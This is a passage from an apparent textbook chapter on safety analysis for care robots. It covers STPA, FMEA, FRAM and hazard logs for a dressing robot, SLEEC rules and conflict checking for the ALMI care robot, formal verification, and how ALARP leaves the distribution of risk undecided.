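System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Zhou and Chen adapted for E-LENS, helps a team work out how a harm could occur. It treats safety as a matter of control, whether by software, a person or an organisation. A *loss* in STPA is the violation of something a person values, so it can include harm to a person's dignity as well as loss of life. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the four steps of STPA and adapts them to AI.

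First, the team lists the losses, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary within which it has some control. One loss is the woman's dignity, and one hazard is that outsiders can see her undressed. The curtains are inside the boundary, but the neighbour's window isn't. Second, the team draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The robot commands the curtain motor, the woman commands the robot by voice, and the support team can override both.

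In the third step, the team asks how each command could cause a hazard. The robot might fail to close the curtains, close them when it shouldn't, close them too late or stop halfway. The worked example in E-LENS considers only whether the system gives an explanation or fails to give one. A team that took the same shortcut would miss the hazard of the robot closing the curtains after the nightdress is already off.

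In the fourth step, the team looks for causes. Suppose the motor jams and no sensor reports the curtains' position. The software would record the curtains as closed and go on to undress her. The cause is missing feedback, which leads to the requirement that the robot must not begin undressing her until a sensor confirms that the curtains are closed.

Rismani and colleagues add non-physical losses, such as loss of privacy or autonomy. They also warn that who controls whom can change. An alert system nominally advises doctors, for instance, but it controls them if the hospital requires them to follow its alerts. They add that losses can also arise when a model's capabilities change after the team has analysed it. An update that let the dressing robot recognise faces would create a privacy hazard that the original analysis could not have included.

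STPA handles social relationships less well. When a husband and wife decide together how much help she needs, neither is simply controlling the other. The result also depends on what the analysts choose to draw. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts or steps of a system. For each function, the team asks how it could fail, what would follow, what would cause the failure and how anyone would notice. The team scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get a *risk priority number*. For "close the curtains", the failures include no movement, partial closing and closing at the wrong time. FMEA is thorough about individual steps and easy to learn, but it tends to miss harm that occurs when nothing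 fails, such as when a working video link shows the woman undressed to a support worker.

### How people really do the work

All of these methods can go wrong if the team analyses the work as managers describe it. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, focuses on how people actually do it. Analysts observe and interview workers and describe each activity by six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must already be true, what it uses up, what guides it and how much time is available. They then ask how each activity varies from day to day and how these ordinary variations might combine.

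Suppose a support worker looks after 20 homes and has to log in again for every video call. To save time, she leaves the links open. A care worker who is running late asks a care robot to start early. Each shortcut makes sense by itself, but together they put the woman receiving care on a screen that nobody remembers is on. Analysts using FMEA would probably miss this because no part has failed, and those using STPA would find it only if they knew about the shortcuts.

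FRAM has no category for ethical harm, so the team has to supply its own list of values. FRAM also requires real work to observe. Before the robot exists, the team can watch how care workers dress people now, but it has to guess how they will adapt to the robot. The argument for using FRAM here is based on what the method describes, because the trials below tested other methods.

### Evidence from trials

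The interviews by Rismani and colleagues partly tested whether practitioners would want STPA and FMEA. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as an example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, followed by about ten minutes of discussion. Participants welcomed the structure. They thought FMEA paid too little attention to how people would use a system, and liked that STPA starts with people and their values. They doubted that either would work well for a model with many possible uses. None of them was an expert in safety engineering, so the study records first impressions and provides little evidence of how the methods perform.

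In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) later applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image software. They held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such software. The lead author then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its safety filters, and using the product to plan a film. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. Across the three stages, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions.

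Some of these were about image quality, but 12 of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications. For instance, a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, so the software couldn't draw what artists from those groups asked for. STPA also found this hazard, along with problems between teams, such as ethics staff sending their requirements too late for engineers to act on them. These results are good evidence that the methods can reveal ethical hazards without modification, but weaker evidence that they reveal most of them, since the researchers did the analysis themselves and could compare the results only with published concerns.

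*From Silos to Systems* extends the evidence to medicine. Its lead author analysed a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies and a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give, as well as image generators. The sepsis model could pass an accuracy or fairness audit even though a doctor who trusted or misread an imperfect alert might misdiagnose a baby. STPA identified this hazard because it covers the doctor as well as the model. Cody, Freeman and Beling (2024), in *On the role of loss-driven systems analysis in assessing AI ethics*, similarly argue for using STPA to identify the safeguards needed around a model.

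*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared the questions behind IEEE 7000 with ordinary product planning. Participants planned a smart teddy bear, a bicycle-courier app and a telemedicine system, using either the three moral theories or ordinary planning. With the theories, they produced more than three times as many ideas about values and anticipated harm to a wider range of people. But ordinary product planning is a weak comparison, because its purpose is to choose features. Spiekermann was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. A fairer test would compare the questions with STPA and count the serious hazards each missed.

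Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, tried a method closer to the dressing robot. It adapts the hazard and operability study, in which a group imagines each intended behaviour happening too much, too late or not at all. In a proof-of-concept study, the ethical version identified diverse hazards of an assistive robot. None of these studies tracked which predicted harms occurred once a product was in use.

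The methods all help to make a product less harmful, but Rismani and colleagues stress that the methods can't settle whether society should have it. More trials won't remove this limit. A council and its residents would still have to decide whether the council should buy dressing robots instead of employing carers.

### A hazard log for the dressing robot

The team records each hazard in a row of a *hazard log*. For injuries, it can build on existing work such as *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025), which presents a safety controller for the task. For dignity, the team needs more specific terms. *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots* (Wilson and Tickle-Degnen, 2018) includes privacy, autonomy, freedom from pain and a sense of identity as parts of dignity. Identity is easy to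 overlook, but a robot that can manage only loose tracksuits would keep the woman from dressing like herself.

The following log is an illustration, and a real team would take its ratings from the people it consulted.

| Hazard | Cause | People affected | Severity | Candidate control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support worker sees user undressed | Video opens with every call | User, husband, support worker | Privacy: high | Start with sound only; user chooses whether to add video |
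| Neighbours see user undressed | Curtain motor jams and no sensor reports it | User | Dignity: high | Confirm that curtains are closed before starting |
| Robot carries on after user says "stop" | Few people with her accent in the speech training data | User | Autonomy: high; injury: moderate | Stop button within reach; pause at unclear speech |
| Sleeve strains a stiff shoulder | Fabric snags | User | Injury: high | Limit the force and release the garment |
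| User gets cold while half-dressed | Robot waits for support team | User | Injury: moderate | Heat the room first; cover her before calling |
| User gives up clothes she likes | Robot handles only loose garments | User | Identity: moderate | Test with users' own clothes |
| User loses her daily visitor | Provider cuts visits after installation | User, care workers | Wellbeing: high | Agreement to keep visits |

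Controls can create new hazards. If the robot pauses whenever speech is unclear, it may leave her cold and half-dressed. If calls begin with sound only, the support worker may not see that she has fallen. The team therefore has to repeat the analysis after choosing controls. It will often need exceptions, which it can write as SLEEC rules. The developer cannot deal with the last row, because only the care provider can promise to keep the visits. That row also raises the question of who bears the risk and who benefits, and a log organised by hazard does not show this.

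A reviewer can check that every capability appears in at least one row of the log, that every unsafe command from the STPA leads to a control, and that every group consulted can find its concerns there. Researchers are starting to automate hazard analysis for robots that use language models. But no check can show that the log is complete, so the claim that the team has found every credible hazard remains an assumption in the case.

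### Rating harm that is not injury

Severity is the hardest column to fill in. Injury scales work because almost everyone agrees that a broken arm is worse than a bruise. People disagree much more about how severe a humiliation is. One user may not mind a support worker seeing her undressed, while another would rather stay in bed all day than allow it. Small humiliations also add up if they happen every morning.

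In their study of image generators, Rismani and colleagues scored failures on unmodified scales from the car industry. The dressing robot shows why this is risky. Suppose the team gives a strained shoulder 6 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection. Its risk priority number is 6 × 3 × 4 = 72. A neighbour seeing the woman through half-closed curtains might get the same scores for likelihood and detection. On a scale of injury, its severity is 1 and its priority number is 12. If the woman herself would rate its severity as 9, the number is 108, so the choice of scale determines whether this hazard ranks above or below the strained shoulder. Multiplying the scores is questionable even for injuries, because a 9 on such a scale is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad.

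Unfairness is even harder to assess because it lies in a pattern of events. If the robot fails to understand "stop" four times as often for people with one accent, it treats them unfairly, even if each failure causes only brief annoyance. The team has to compare failure rates between groups, which it can't do by scoring one event at a time. Likelihood is uncertain too. A researcher interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* said of some social harms that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

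One response is to ask the people affected to rate the harm. Rismani and colleagues suggest that participatory methods could guide this part of FMEA. Such ratings are better informed than an engineer's guess, but people who have put up with indignity for years may rate it as normal. Averages can also hide how severe the harm is for the person who suffers most. If nine users rate being seen by a support worker at 2 and one rates it at 10, the average is 2.8, which looks like a minor problem.

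IEEE 7000 has people rank values instead. They consider, among other things, whether the organisation is using anyone merely as a means, whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking, and what existing ethical guidelines require. Law and human rights agreements can move a value up the list, so privacy would rank high even if the shop's customers cared more about getting help. This protects important values from being outvoted, but it doesn't rank hazards. A high rank for privacy doesn't show whether filming a visitor's shoes matters more than leaving a user cold. The organisation's own executives also help rank the values.

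STPA does not score hazards, so a harm such as humiliation can't be overlooked because it scored low. Every hazard that could lead to a loss gets a constraint, however likely it is. But a team with 60 hazards and money for 20 controls still has to choose, and without a ranking from the method, someone will probably make one informally and not record the reasons. The team also needs some idea of how large a risk is to weigh it against cost in the ALARP test.

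The most defensible approach is probably to keep a separate scale for each kind of harm, as in the log above, and to require a control or a written justification for anything rated high on any scale. The team can tie each rating to facts that a reviewer can check, such as how often the harm would occur, how long it would last, who would see it and whether the user could stop it. People must still decide where "high" begins, and two careful teams may decide differently. Where the people consulted disagree, the log should contain both ratings and the reasons for them, because an average would not reflect the view of either the woman who doesn't mind the camera or the one who would rather stay in bed.

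## Turning ethical principles into testable rules

Once a hazard log records that a robot could override its user's refusal, someone has to decide what counts as a refusal, how the robot will detect one, what it must do in response, and for how long. Calinescu and colleagues propose a five-stage process for making these decisions and illustrate it with ALMI, the prototype care robot that helps its user cook pasta and calls for help after a fall.

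1. The team *specifies the robot's capabilities*, meaning what it can perceive and do.
2. Engineers, ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users *elicit rules*, working from principles to what the robot must do in particular situations.
3. Software *checks the rules* for contradictions, gaps and other logical faults.
4. Engineers *implement the rules* in the training data and in guardrails, which are programs that block forbidden actions while the robot is running.
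5. Engineers *verify the design* to show that it obeys the rules.

The team often has to return to an earlier stage, for instance because a rule depends on something the robot can't yet detect. Even a flawless proof in stage 5 is of little use if the rules from stage 2 don't match what the user wants.

### From a principle to a measurement

ALMI's developers chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The tasks require the robot to notice a person on the floor, hear a smoke alarm and call emergency support. When researchers later considered beneficence and autonomy, they added capabilities that a purely functional specification would have left out. The robot should know when a meal is due, because a user with cognitive impairments may forget to eat. It should also recognise whether the user is busy, postpone a reminder, and find out whether the user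 agrees to a call for help.

No sensor measures autonomy, so the team chooses a *proxy*, something the robot can measure or do that stands in for the principle. After a fall, the proxy for autonomy is the user's assent. The robot measures assent through speech recognition, and the result appears in the rules as "humanAssents".

A proxy is always narrower than its principle. A user might say yes because the robot frightens her, or say nothing now but have told her doctor last week that she never wants an ambulance. The measurement can fail too. The rule language assumes that every measurement gives an immediate answer, but a person on the floor may need half a minute to reply. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* that a robot can read some quantities, such as temperature,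 almost with certainty, but has to infer others. It might estimate distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, yet a rule about distress would look the same as a rule about temperature.

The safety case therefore needs two separate claims. The first is that assent is a fair stand-in for autonomy in this situation, which the team can support by asking users but can't prove. The second is that the robot recognises assent reliably, which engineers can test with speakers of different ages and accents. The team must also decide how long an answer remains valid, because consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot updates its model of its surroundings many times a second.

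### How to read a SLEEC rule

The process produces *SLEEC rules*, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. Each rule names an event after "when" and a response after "then", often with a deadline after "within". An exception follows "unless" and may have its own response. The table shows three of ALMI's rules, with capital letters for events and small letters for measurements.

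| Rule | When | Then | Unless | In that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied | RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | – | – |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents | not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

Getir Yaman's team developed the language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred it to the "if-then-else" of ordinary programming. But its resemblance to English can mislead readers, and "unless" is the word they are most likely to misread. If R3 ended after "unless not humanAssents", many readers would think the robot must not call if the user refuses. The refusal would only remove the duty to call, and another part of the robot's program could still make it call.

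Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, defend this reading with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome." It means that she attends if she isn't in Rome. It suggests that she stays away if she is, but this isn't part of its meaning, because a speaker could add "and if she is in Rome she may join remotely" without contradiction. A team that wants to prohibit something therefore has to write the prohibition explicitly, as in the last column of R3.

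An exception to a rule can have its own exception. In the rule that Troquard and colleagues use throughout, a nursing-home robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If she is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The last exception that applies takes precedence, so changing the order of the exceptions can change what the robot does. This order ranks relief from distress above privacy, and whoever writes the rule should be able to justify that ranking.

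When "within" follows "not", it sets the length of a ban, so R3 forbids the call for four minutes. The language requires a time limit on every ban because an unlimited one would permanently disable the capability. Some of the experts who tested the language for Getir Yaman and colleagues found this restrictive, and also had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with numbers. But the requirement is useful because the team must decide how long a refusal should bind the robot, which "respect the user's refusal" does not specify.

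Even R1, the simplest rule with an exception, has a gap. If the user is busy at noon, the robot postpones the reminder, but none of these three rules requires it to try again, so it could obey all three and still let her go without lunch.

### A fall, a refusal and a fire

R2 and R3 can contradict each other, although each looks reasonable on its own. If the user falls and refuses help at once, R3 forbids a call until minute P, counted from the fall. If a smoke alarm sounds at minute a, R2 requires a call between minute a and minute a + 2. When a + 2 is at most P, the ban covers that whole period, so the robot cannot obey both rules.

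Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their table of rules and three in their text. This calculation uses the table's figure, P = 4. If an alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall, the robot cannot both obey the ban and call in time. For example, an alarm at minute 1 requires a call by minute 3, but the ban lasts until minute 4. With a three-minute ban, only alarms in the first minute would cause this conflict.

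One suggested solution is to cut the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot must call by minute 2 and can do so during the second minute. Later alarms leave it more time, so the contradiction disappears for every alarm that sounds at or after the fall.

It can still occur if the alarm sounds first. For example, the alarm might sound 90 seconds before the user falls and refuses help. If the robot hasn't called by then, it has 30 seconds left to do so, and the one-minute ban covers all of them. The robot could avoid this by calling as soon as it hears an alarm, but R2 allows it to wait.

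The shorter ban also has an ethical drawback: the user's refusal used to bind the robot for four minutes and now binds it for only one, after which the rules neither require nor forbid a call. Consistent rules can also still produce unreasonable behaviour. Under the original four-minute ban, an alarm at minute 2.5 creates no contradiction, because the robot can call between minutes 4 and 4.5 without breaking any rule. But if there were a fire, the robot would have to wait 90 seconds before calling because of an unrelated refusal.

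Giving the smoke alarm priority over the ban would be more direct and would let the team keep the four minutes. An ordinary exception can't easily do this, because the language evaluates an exception's condition when the fall occurs, and the alarm may sound later. The team would need a separate order of priority between rules. Choosing between these repairs is an ethical decision, though it looks like a technical one.

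### A user who can't answer

R3 is also faulty by itself. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the condition "not humanAssents" is true. The robot may not call for four minutes, and R3 does not require it to call afterwards. The rule treats silence as refusal when the user most needs help.

The corrected rule, which Calinescu and colleagues call R3′, applies the ban only if the user does not assent *and* is responsive. It also includes the shorter ban. An unresponsive user now falls under the main part of the rule, so the robot must call within four minutes. The team must then return to the first stage, because the robot needs a new capability to detect whether the user is responsive. For example, it might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained model to detect a response.

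Somebody then has to decide how long the robot waits and how often it repeats the question. A user who has taken out her hearing aid may seem unresponsive and get an ambulance she would have refused. This mistake is usually less serious than leaving an unconscious person on the floor.

### Software that finds faults in rules

A careful reader can find these faults by hand when there are only three rules. The full set for ALMI has 39 rules, which makes 741 possible pairs, so teams use software. There are two kinds of checker.

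The pairwise checker compares two rules at a time. It translates each rule into a formal description of the sequences of events and clock ticks that the rule allows. It then runs the two descriptions together and searches for a point where the rules together allow no event, so that either only the clock can advance or nothing can. It also reports a rule as redundant if another rule already forbids everything it forbids.

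Getir Yaman and colleagues illustrate a conflict between two rules for a firefighting drone. One rule requires the drone to fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is cool. The other forbids it to fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm, perhaps because its operators are standing there. The checker found a sequence in which the battery becomes critical and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the first rule requires the drone to go home while the second still forbids it.

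The checker found eight conflicting pairs and 22 redundant pairs among 17 rules for the drone, and the experts confirmed that all were genuine. Experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering had supplied 13 of the rules, and the researchers wrote the other four. Removing and combining rules left nine. For a dressing robot, the checker found three conflicts and six redundancies among 21 rules. The three conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability. Finding such mundane errors is still useful, since an engineer who received both versions might implement only one.

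Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three rules. Suppose one rule requires a robot to remind its user to take a pill, and the reminder must come within 30 minutes of the pill being due. A second rule forbids the robot to speak for 15 minutes after the user starts a phone call, and a third forbids it to speak for 20 minutes after a visitor arrives. If the user starts a call just as the pill is due and a visitor arrives ten minutes later, the two bans together cover the full 30 minutes, although either ban alone would have left time for the reminder.

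The *whole-ruleset* checker deals with this kind of problem. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) translate all the rules into logical formulas. A program then searches for a possible history, a timed sequence of events and measurements, that satisfies the formulas. This method can also compare the rules with what the team wants to achieve or prevent. Let L be the set of histories that obey every rule.

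- The rules are *over-restrictive* if no history in L contains some behaviour that the team wants.
- They are *insufficient* if at least one history in L contains some behaviour that the team wants to prevent.

In one example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave her within 15 minutes of that call. The team also wants it to stay with her for at least 30 minutes after the fall. The two rules require the robot to leave by minute 25 (10 + 15), so it cannot follow them and stay as long as the team wants. A check for contradictions between the two rules would miss this problem because they are consistent with each other.

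The unconscious user is a similar case. Calinescu and colleagues report that this checker identifies R3 as over-restrictive, but only because the team has specified that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person. It could also detect the missed lunch if someone entered "the user never hears about her meal" as a concern. The checker searches more thoroughly than people can, but only for concerns that people have thought to enter.

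Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine systems, including ALMI, a driver-monitoring system and a tool for directing patients in an emergency department. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a philosopher, wrote 233 rules, and the evaluation covered 62 faults. All eight were co-authors of the paper, but none had designed the checker. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same exercise but reports 40 faults. Depending on the count, groups with relevant expertise produced roughly one fault for every four to six rules, which is a good reason not to rely on reading the rules through.

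The whole-ruleset checker can also miss conflicts, because it looks only for situations in which one rule directly blocks the response that another requires. Feng and colleagues exclude conflicts that develop without such a block, so a clean result doesn't rule them out. They didn't compare the detection rates of this checker and the pairwise one, because the two define faults differently. A team can reasonably use both, and should state in the safety case which faults each one covers.

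### Making the results understandable

Reporting a fault is useful only if the people who wrote the rules can understand the report. Early versions of the whole-ruleset tool listed every measurement at every moment. For the conflict between ALMI's fall and smoke-alarm rules, the output contained 15 measurements, and participants used three of them. Kolyakov and colleagues removed the irrelevant measurements and tested the new version with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved faults faster with it. However, each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also had autocomplete, so the clearer output may not explain the whole improvement. When the tool listed more than four rules that might need changing, participants found the list less helpful.

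Language models can explain faults in the rules in plain English. For a conflict about a fall, the pairwise checker's output might list the fall, an emergency level and a long row of clock ticks. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, give this output to a language model together with the rules and a description of the robot. The model describes a scenario in which the rules conflict and suggests two repairs.

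Two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics tested the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to correct four faults in one case study with the language model's help, then 25 minutes to correct four in another without it. With help, both groups corrected all four, and one group finished in twelve and a half minutes. Without it, both ran out of time after correcting two. The average time per corrected fault was 63% lower with help.

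This is encouraging but weak evidence, since there were only two groups. Both used the language model first, so tiredness might account for some of the difference. The study also measures speed rather than accuracy. Kleijwegt and colleagues report that participants had some trouble with incorrect syntax in the suggestions, but give no error rate for the explanations or the repairs. Running the checker again would catch a repair that introduces a new contradiction, but not one that resolves the conflict by deleting the user's right to refuse.

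Language models may also help before any conflict appears. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* applies them to the meaning of the capabilities, as Kleijwegt and colleagues note. A logical checker can't link "CallAmbulance" to "CallEmergencySupport" unless someone supplies the connection, so it could miss a conflict between a rule that requires one and a rule that forbids the other. A person should confirm each connection the model proposes, since a false one could make the checker report conflicts that don't exist.

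### Keeping the meaning during implementation

Engineers next translate the corrected rules into training data and guardrails. Calinescu and colleagues write that after a fall, ALMI's guardrail prevents the call "unless humanAssents holds", except when something of higher priority applies, such as a smoke alarm. This description appears to omit the responsiveness test they had just added. The table compares what the robot would do in each version if there were no fire.

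| User after a fall | R3 | R3′ | Guardrail as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Must call within 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes | May call |
| Refuses | Must not call for 4 minutes | Must not call for 1 minute | Must not call |
| Doesn't respond | Must not call for 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes | Must not call |

The last row matters most. If engineers built the guardrail from this description, it would block the call for an unconscious user, the fault that R3′ was meant to remove. The description also sets no time limit on the ban, but it does give fire priority over refusal, which is safer than anything in R3′.

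The researchers may well have had the full rule in mind, since this is one sentence in a paper rather than a program. But engineers often work from one-sentence summaries, and "don't call without assent" sounds like a fair summary of R3′. The omission could also affect training. The paper's example training situations include falls with and without assent, and a developer who used only those two labels would again group silence with refusal.

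A traceable record makes such errors easier to find if it links the guardrail to the exact rule and not just to "autonomy". The team can also turn each row of the table into a test. Three simulated falls, in which an actor agrees, refuses or lies still, would expose this mistake. The rules are also difficult to enforce on a working robot, because its sensors may be wrong about which row applies.

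### Checking the design against the rules

In the final stage, engineers check a formal model of the robot's control software. They can draw it in RoboChart, a notation that represents the software as states, such as "idle" or "fetching ingredients", and the events that move the robot between them. A program translates the diagram into the same mathematical form as the rules and searches for a sequence of events that the design permits but a rule forbids.

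Calinescu and colleagues consider a hypothetical design in which engineers have inadvertently given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The program finds a sequence of events that breaks R3. At mealtime, when the user isn't busy, the robot tells her about the meal and begins to fetch ingredients, and then she falls. The robot takes three minutes to stop this task and two more to confirm that she agrees to a call and make it, for a total of five minutes when R3 allows four.

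In this example, the robot detects the fall, recognises her assent and places the call, so each part could pass its own tests. The delay comes from the order in which the software does these and other tasks, and testers would find it only if they staged a fall while the robot was busy. The automated search covers every sequence that the model allows, so it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of that combination.

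Getir Yaman and colleagues found a comparable error in the drone's design. One rule requires the drone to go home when its battery is critical, but to sound an alarm instead if a person is nearby and the temperature is very high. The design sent the drone home without checking again for people. Only two of the drone's nine remaining rules applied to the modelled design, which broke one of them. The dressing robot's design broke one of its five rules. When the team showed that violation to an expert in the field, the expert judged a one-minute deadline in the design too strict, so the engineers could relax it. A violation thus prompts discussion of whether to change the design or the requirement.

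This kind of verification is the most rigorous step, but it checks only a model of the system. The proof assumes that the camera detects the fall and the speech software recognises "no" correctly. It also assumes that the finished program behaves like the diagram, although tools that generate code from the diagram reduce the risk of a mismatch. Large models may have too many possible states to search exhaustively, in which case engineers have to simplify the model or use mathematical proof or ordinary simulation instead.

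### The Ethical Requirements Stack

SLEEC rules suit events that a machine can detect and actions that it can take. Many ethical requirements concern something else, such as how a company explains its use of data. Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson (2026), in *The Ethical Requirements Stack*, offer an alternative for teams that develop software in short cycles and revise their plans after each one. It has four layers, and they illustrate them with privacy in a fitness-tracking app:

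- A *theme* states a broad aim: comply with European data protection law, including its provisions on consent and deletion.
- An *epic* sets an objective: users can withdraw their consent to data collection at any time.
- A *feature* describes part of the product: clear consent screens with controls for permissions.
- A *story* gives developers a task: let users view, change or delete their data whenever they wish.

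Developers can trace a story to its theme and change one story without rewriting the rest. Software teams already organise ordinary work this way. But the stories are in plain language, so no program can check whether they contradict one another. If another story required the company to keep records of medical emergencies for a year, a person would have to notice that it conflicted with deletion on request.

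Agbese and colleagues tried the method in two workshops of about three hours each. Ten researchers in software engineering, information systems and cybersecurity used cards with ethical questions to write 249 requirements for the app, and ChatGPT generated another 620 from the same material. ChatGPT covered more topics and wrote mostly detailed stories, while the researchers wrote more themes and epics.

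The larger number doesn't show that ChatGPT was better at the task. Its first answers were vague until the researchers refined their instructions, and it sometimes treated a card about identifying the people affected as if it stated an ethical principle. Agbese and colleagues warn that people must filter out irrelevant or invented requirements, but they don't report what proportion of ChatGPT's output was wrong. Both ChatGPT and the researchers neglected the question of who would be affected, which is a serious omission because every later requirement depends on the answer. The workshops show that the method produces an organised list of requirements, but nobody put those requirements into a working app, so it remains unclear whether the list leads to a more ethical product.

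A team could combine the two methods by collecting requirements in the stack, then rewriting those that govern the system's behaviour as SLEEC rules. The story about deletion might become "when the user requests deletion, then delete the data within 24 hours, unless the law requires the company to keep it, then tell the user why". Testers can measure whether the system meets the deadline, and lawyers can dispute the exception. Requirements such as "write consent screens that users understand" are better left in the stack, with user trials as evidence that they are met.

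### Circumstances that no rule covers

Alan Turing doubted that anyone could write rules for what a person should do in every situation, and Calinescu and colleagues quote him when describing an unsolved problem for their own method. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) also says that it is very hard to turn what is obviously reasonable to a person into requirements for a machine. If so, a critic might conclude that rules give false confidence and that developers should train robots to exercise judgement instead.

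A safety case doesn't need a complete set of rules, although the objection does refute any claim to have one. The case covers a stated operating context, such as one adult with mild impairments living alone. Within that context, the rules don't have to describe everything the robot does. ALMI's rules limit a small number of very important decisions, while its ordinary software handles tasks such as carrying a saucepan. A trained model might respond better to an unforeseen event, but nobody could read its policy on refusals beforehand and object to it.

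A gap in the rules is often less dangerous than a rule that applies in situations it wasn't meant for. R3 covered the unconscious user but produced the wrong result. R3′ corrects that, but it would also apply to a grandson asleep on a mattress on the living-room floor. He neither assents nor responds, so the robot would have to call emergency support within four minutes. The team could add an exception for sleeping guests, but the robot would then need to distinguish sleep from unconsciousness, and a mistake could be fatal. It might be wiser to accept an occasional false alarm, or to have the robot first ring a relative who can see the room.

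Every added exception needs its own measurement, test and justification. Feng and colleagues list eight exceptions in ALMI's 39 rules and 20 in the 19 rules for a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a typical system to need tens of rules rather than hundreds, which keeps automated checking feasible. With so few rules, each must cover many situations that its authors never discussed. The team can specify a cautious default for these situations, such as asking a human operator if one will be available.

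There is no agreed test for when to stop adding rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) ends elicitation when the rules are stable and the participants' concerns and conflicts have been dealt with. But a small group of engineers who think alike could reach that point quickly. A better sign is that people who had no part in writing the rules, including users and carers, can no longer find a realistic situation in which the rules give an unacceptable answer. The safety case should record who looked for such situations, which ones they considered and what they changed, and state as an assumption that the rules cover the foreseeable situations. If the system then called emergency support for a sleeping grandson, that would be a defeater for the assumption, and the team would have to revise the rule or narrow the claim.

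## Deciding who bears the risk

A team can have a thorough hazard log and a consistent set of SLEEC rules without having decided who bears the remaining risk. Many safety measures move risk from one person to another. For example, if engineers make a driverless car brake early for pedestrians, its passengers get more sudden stops and the driver behind has less time to react.

British law requires the team to reduce the total risk but gives little guidance on how to divide it among people. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covers risks to employees and to others, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* notes, but several designs can each make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) while endangering different people.

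### Why ALARP leaves the choice open

Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013), in *Interpreting ALARP*, write the ALARP test as a formula. Suppose a design has total risk R and cost C. Slightly rearranged, their definition is that the design is ALARP if no alternative has a lower risk R′ and a cost C′ that meets either of these conditions:

- C′ ≤ C, so the alternative is safer and costs no more.
- (R − R′) / (C′ − C) > k, so the alternative costs more, but each extra pound buys more than an agreed amount of safety, k.

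The formula includes only the total risk, so two designs with the same total risk and the same cost will both pass or both fail, even if they divide that risk differently between pedestrians and passengers. Menon and colleagues add that the law does not require anyone to look for alternatives with an equal risk, so a developer who has found one ALARP design can stop looking.

Teams often hide the choice of who bears the risk by treating each hazard separately. In real safety cases from several industries, Menon and colleagues found the argument that a system's risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the risk from each hazard is ALARP. This argument fails when a measure against one hazard increases another, as when fire protection on a submarine makes drowning more likely. It can also fail when different teams own different risks. For example, realistic military training is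 dangerous for trainees but makes later operations safer. A training team that has to minimise only its own risk might exercise only in daylight, which would leave the same people less prepared for night operations, and neither team would record the transfer of risk.

Under nuclear guidance, a risk transfer should reduce one risk by measurably more than it increases others. This condition compares only amounts of risk, so it would also allow a transfer from people who benefit to people who don't.

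### Ten ways to set priorities

To likelihood and severity, Menon and Alexander add three factors so that a team can describe what it is trading:

- *Exposed population*: who might suffer the harm, such as passengers, other road users, pedestrians and cyclists, or people who live near the road.
- *Area of impact*: where and when the harm occurs. A collision hurts people on the spot, but a traffic jam can delay an ambulance several streets away, and a carcinogenic fuel may cause illness years later.
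- *Cause*: what leads to the harm, such as a security flaw or a component already implicated in a crash.

They use these five factors to derive eight *risk profiles*, each a policy on which risks to reduce first. Two more profiles concern fairness between risks. Most of the examples in this table are adapted from theirs.

| Profile | What the team reduces first | Example, with its price |
|---|---|---|
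| Likelihood | The most common harms | Steadier driving, but a few more missed objects |
| Severity | Rare events that could kill many people | A more sensitive detector, but more needless braking |
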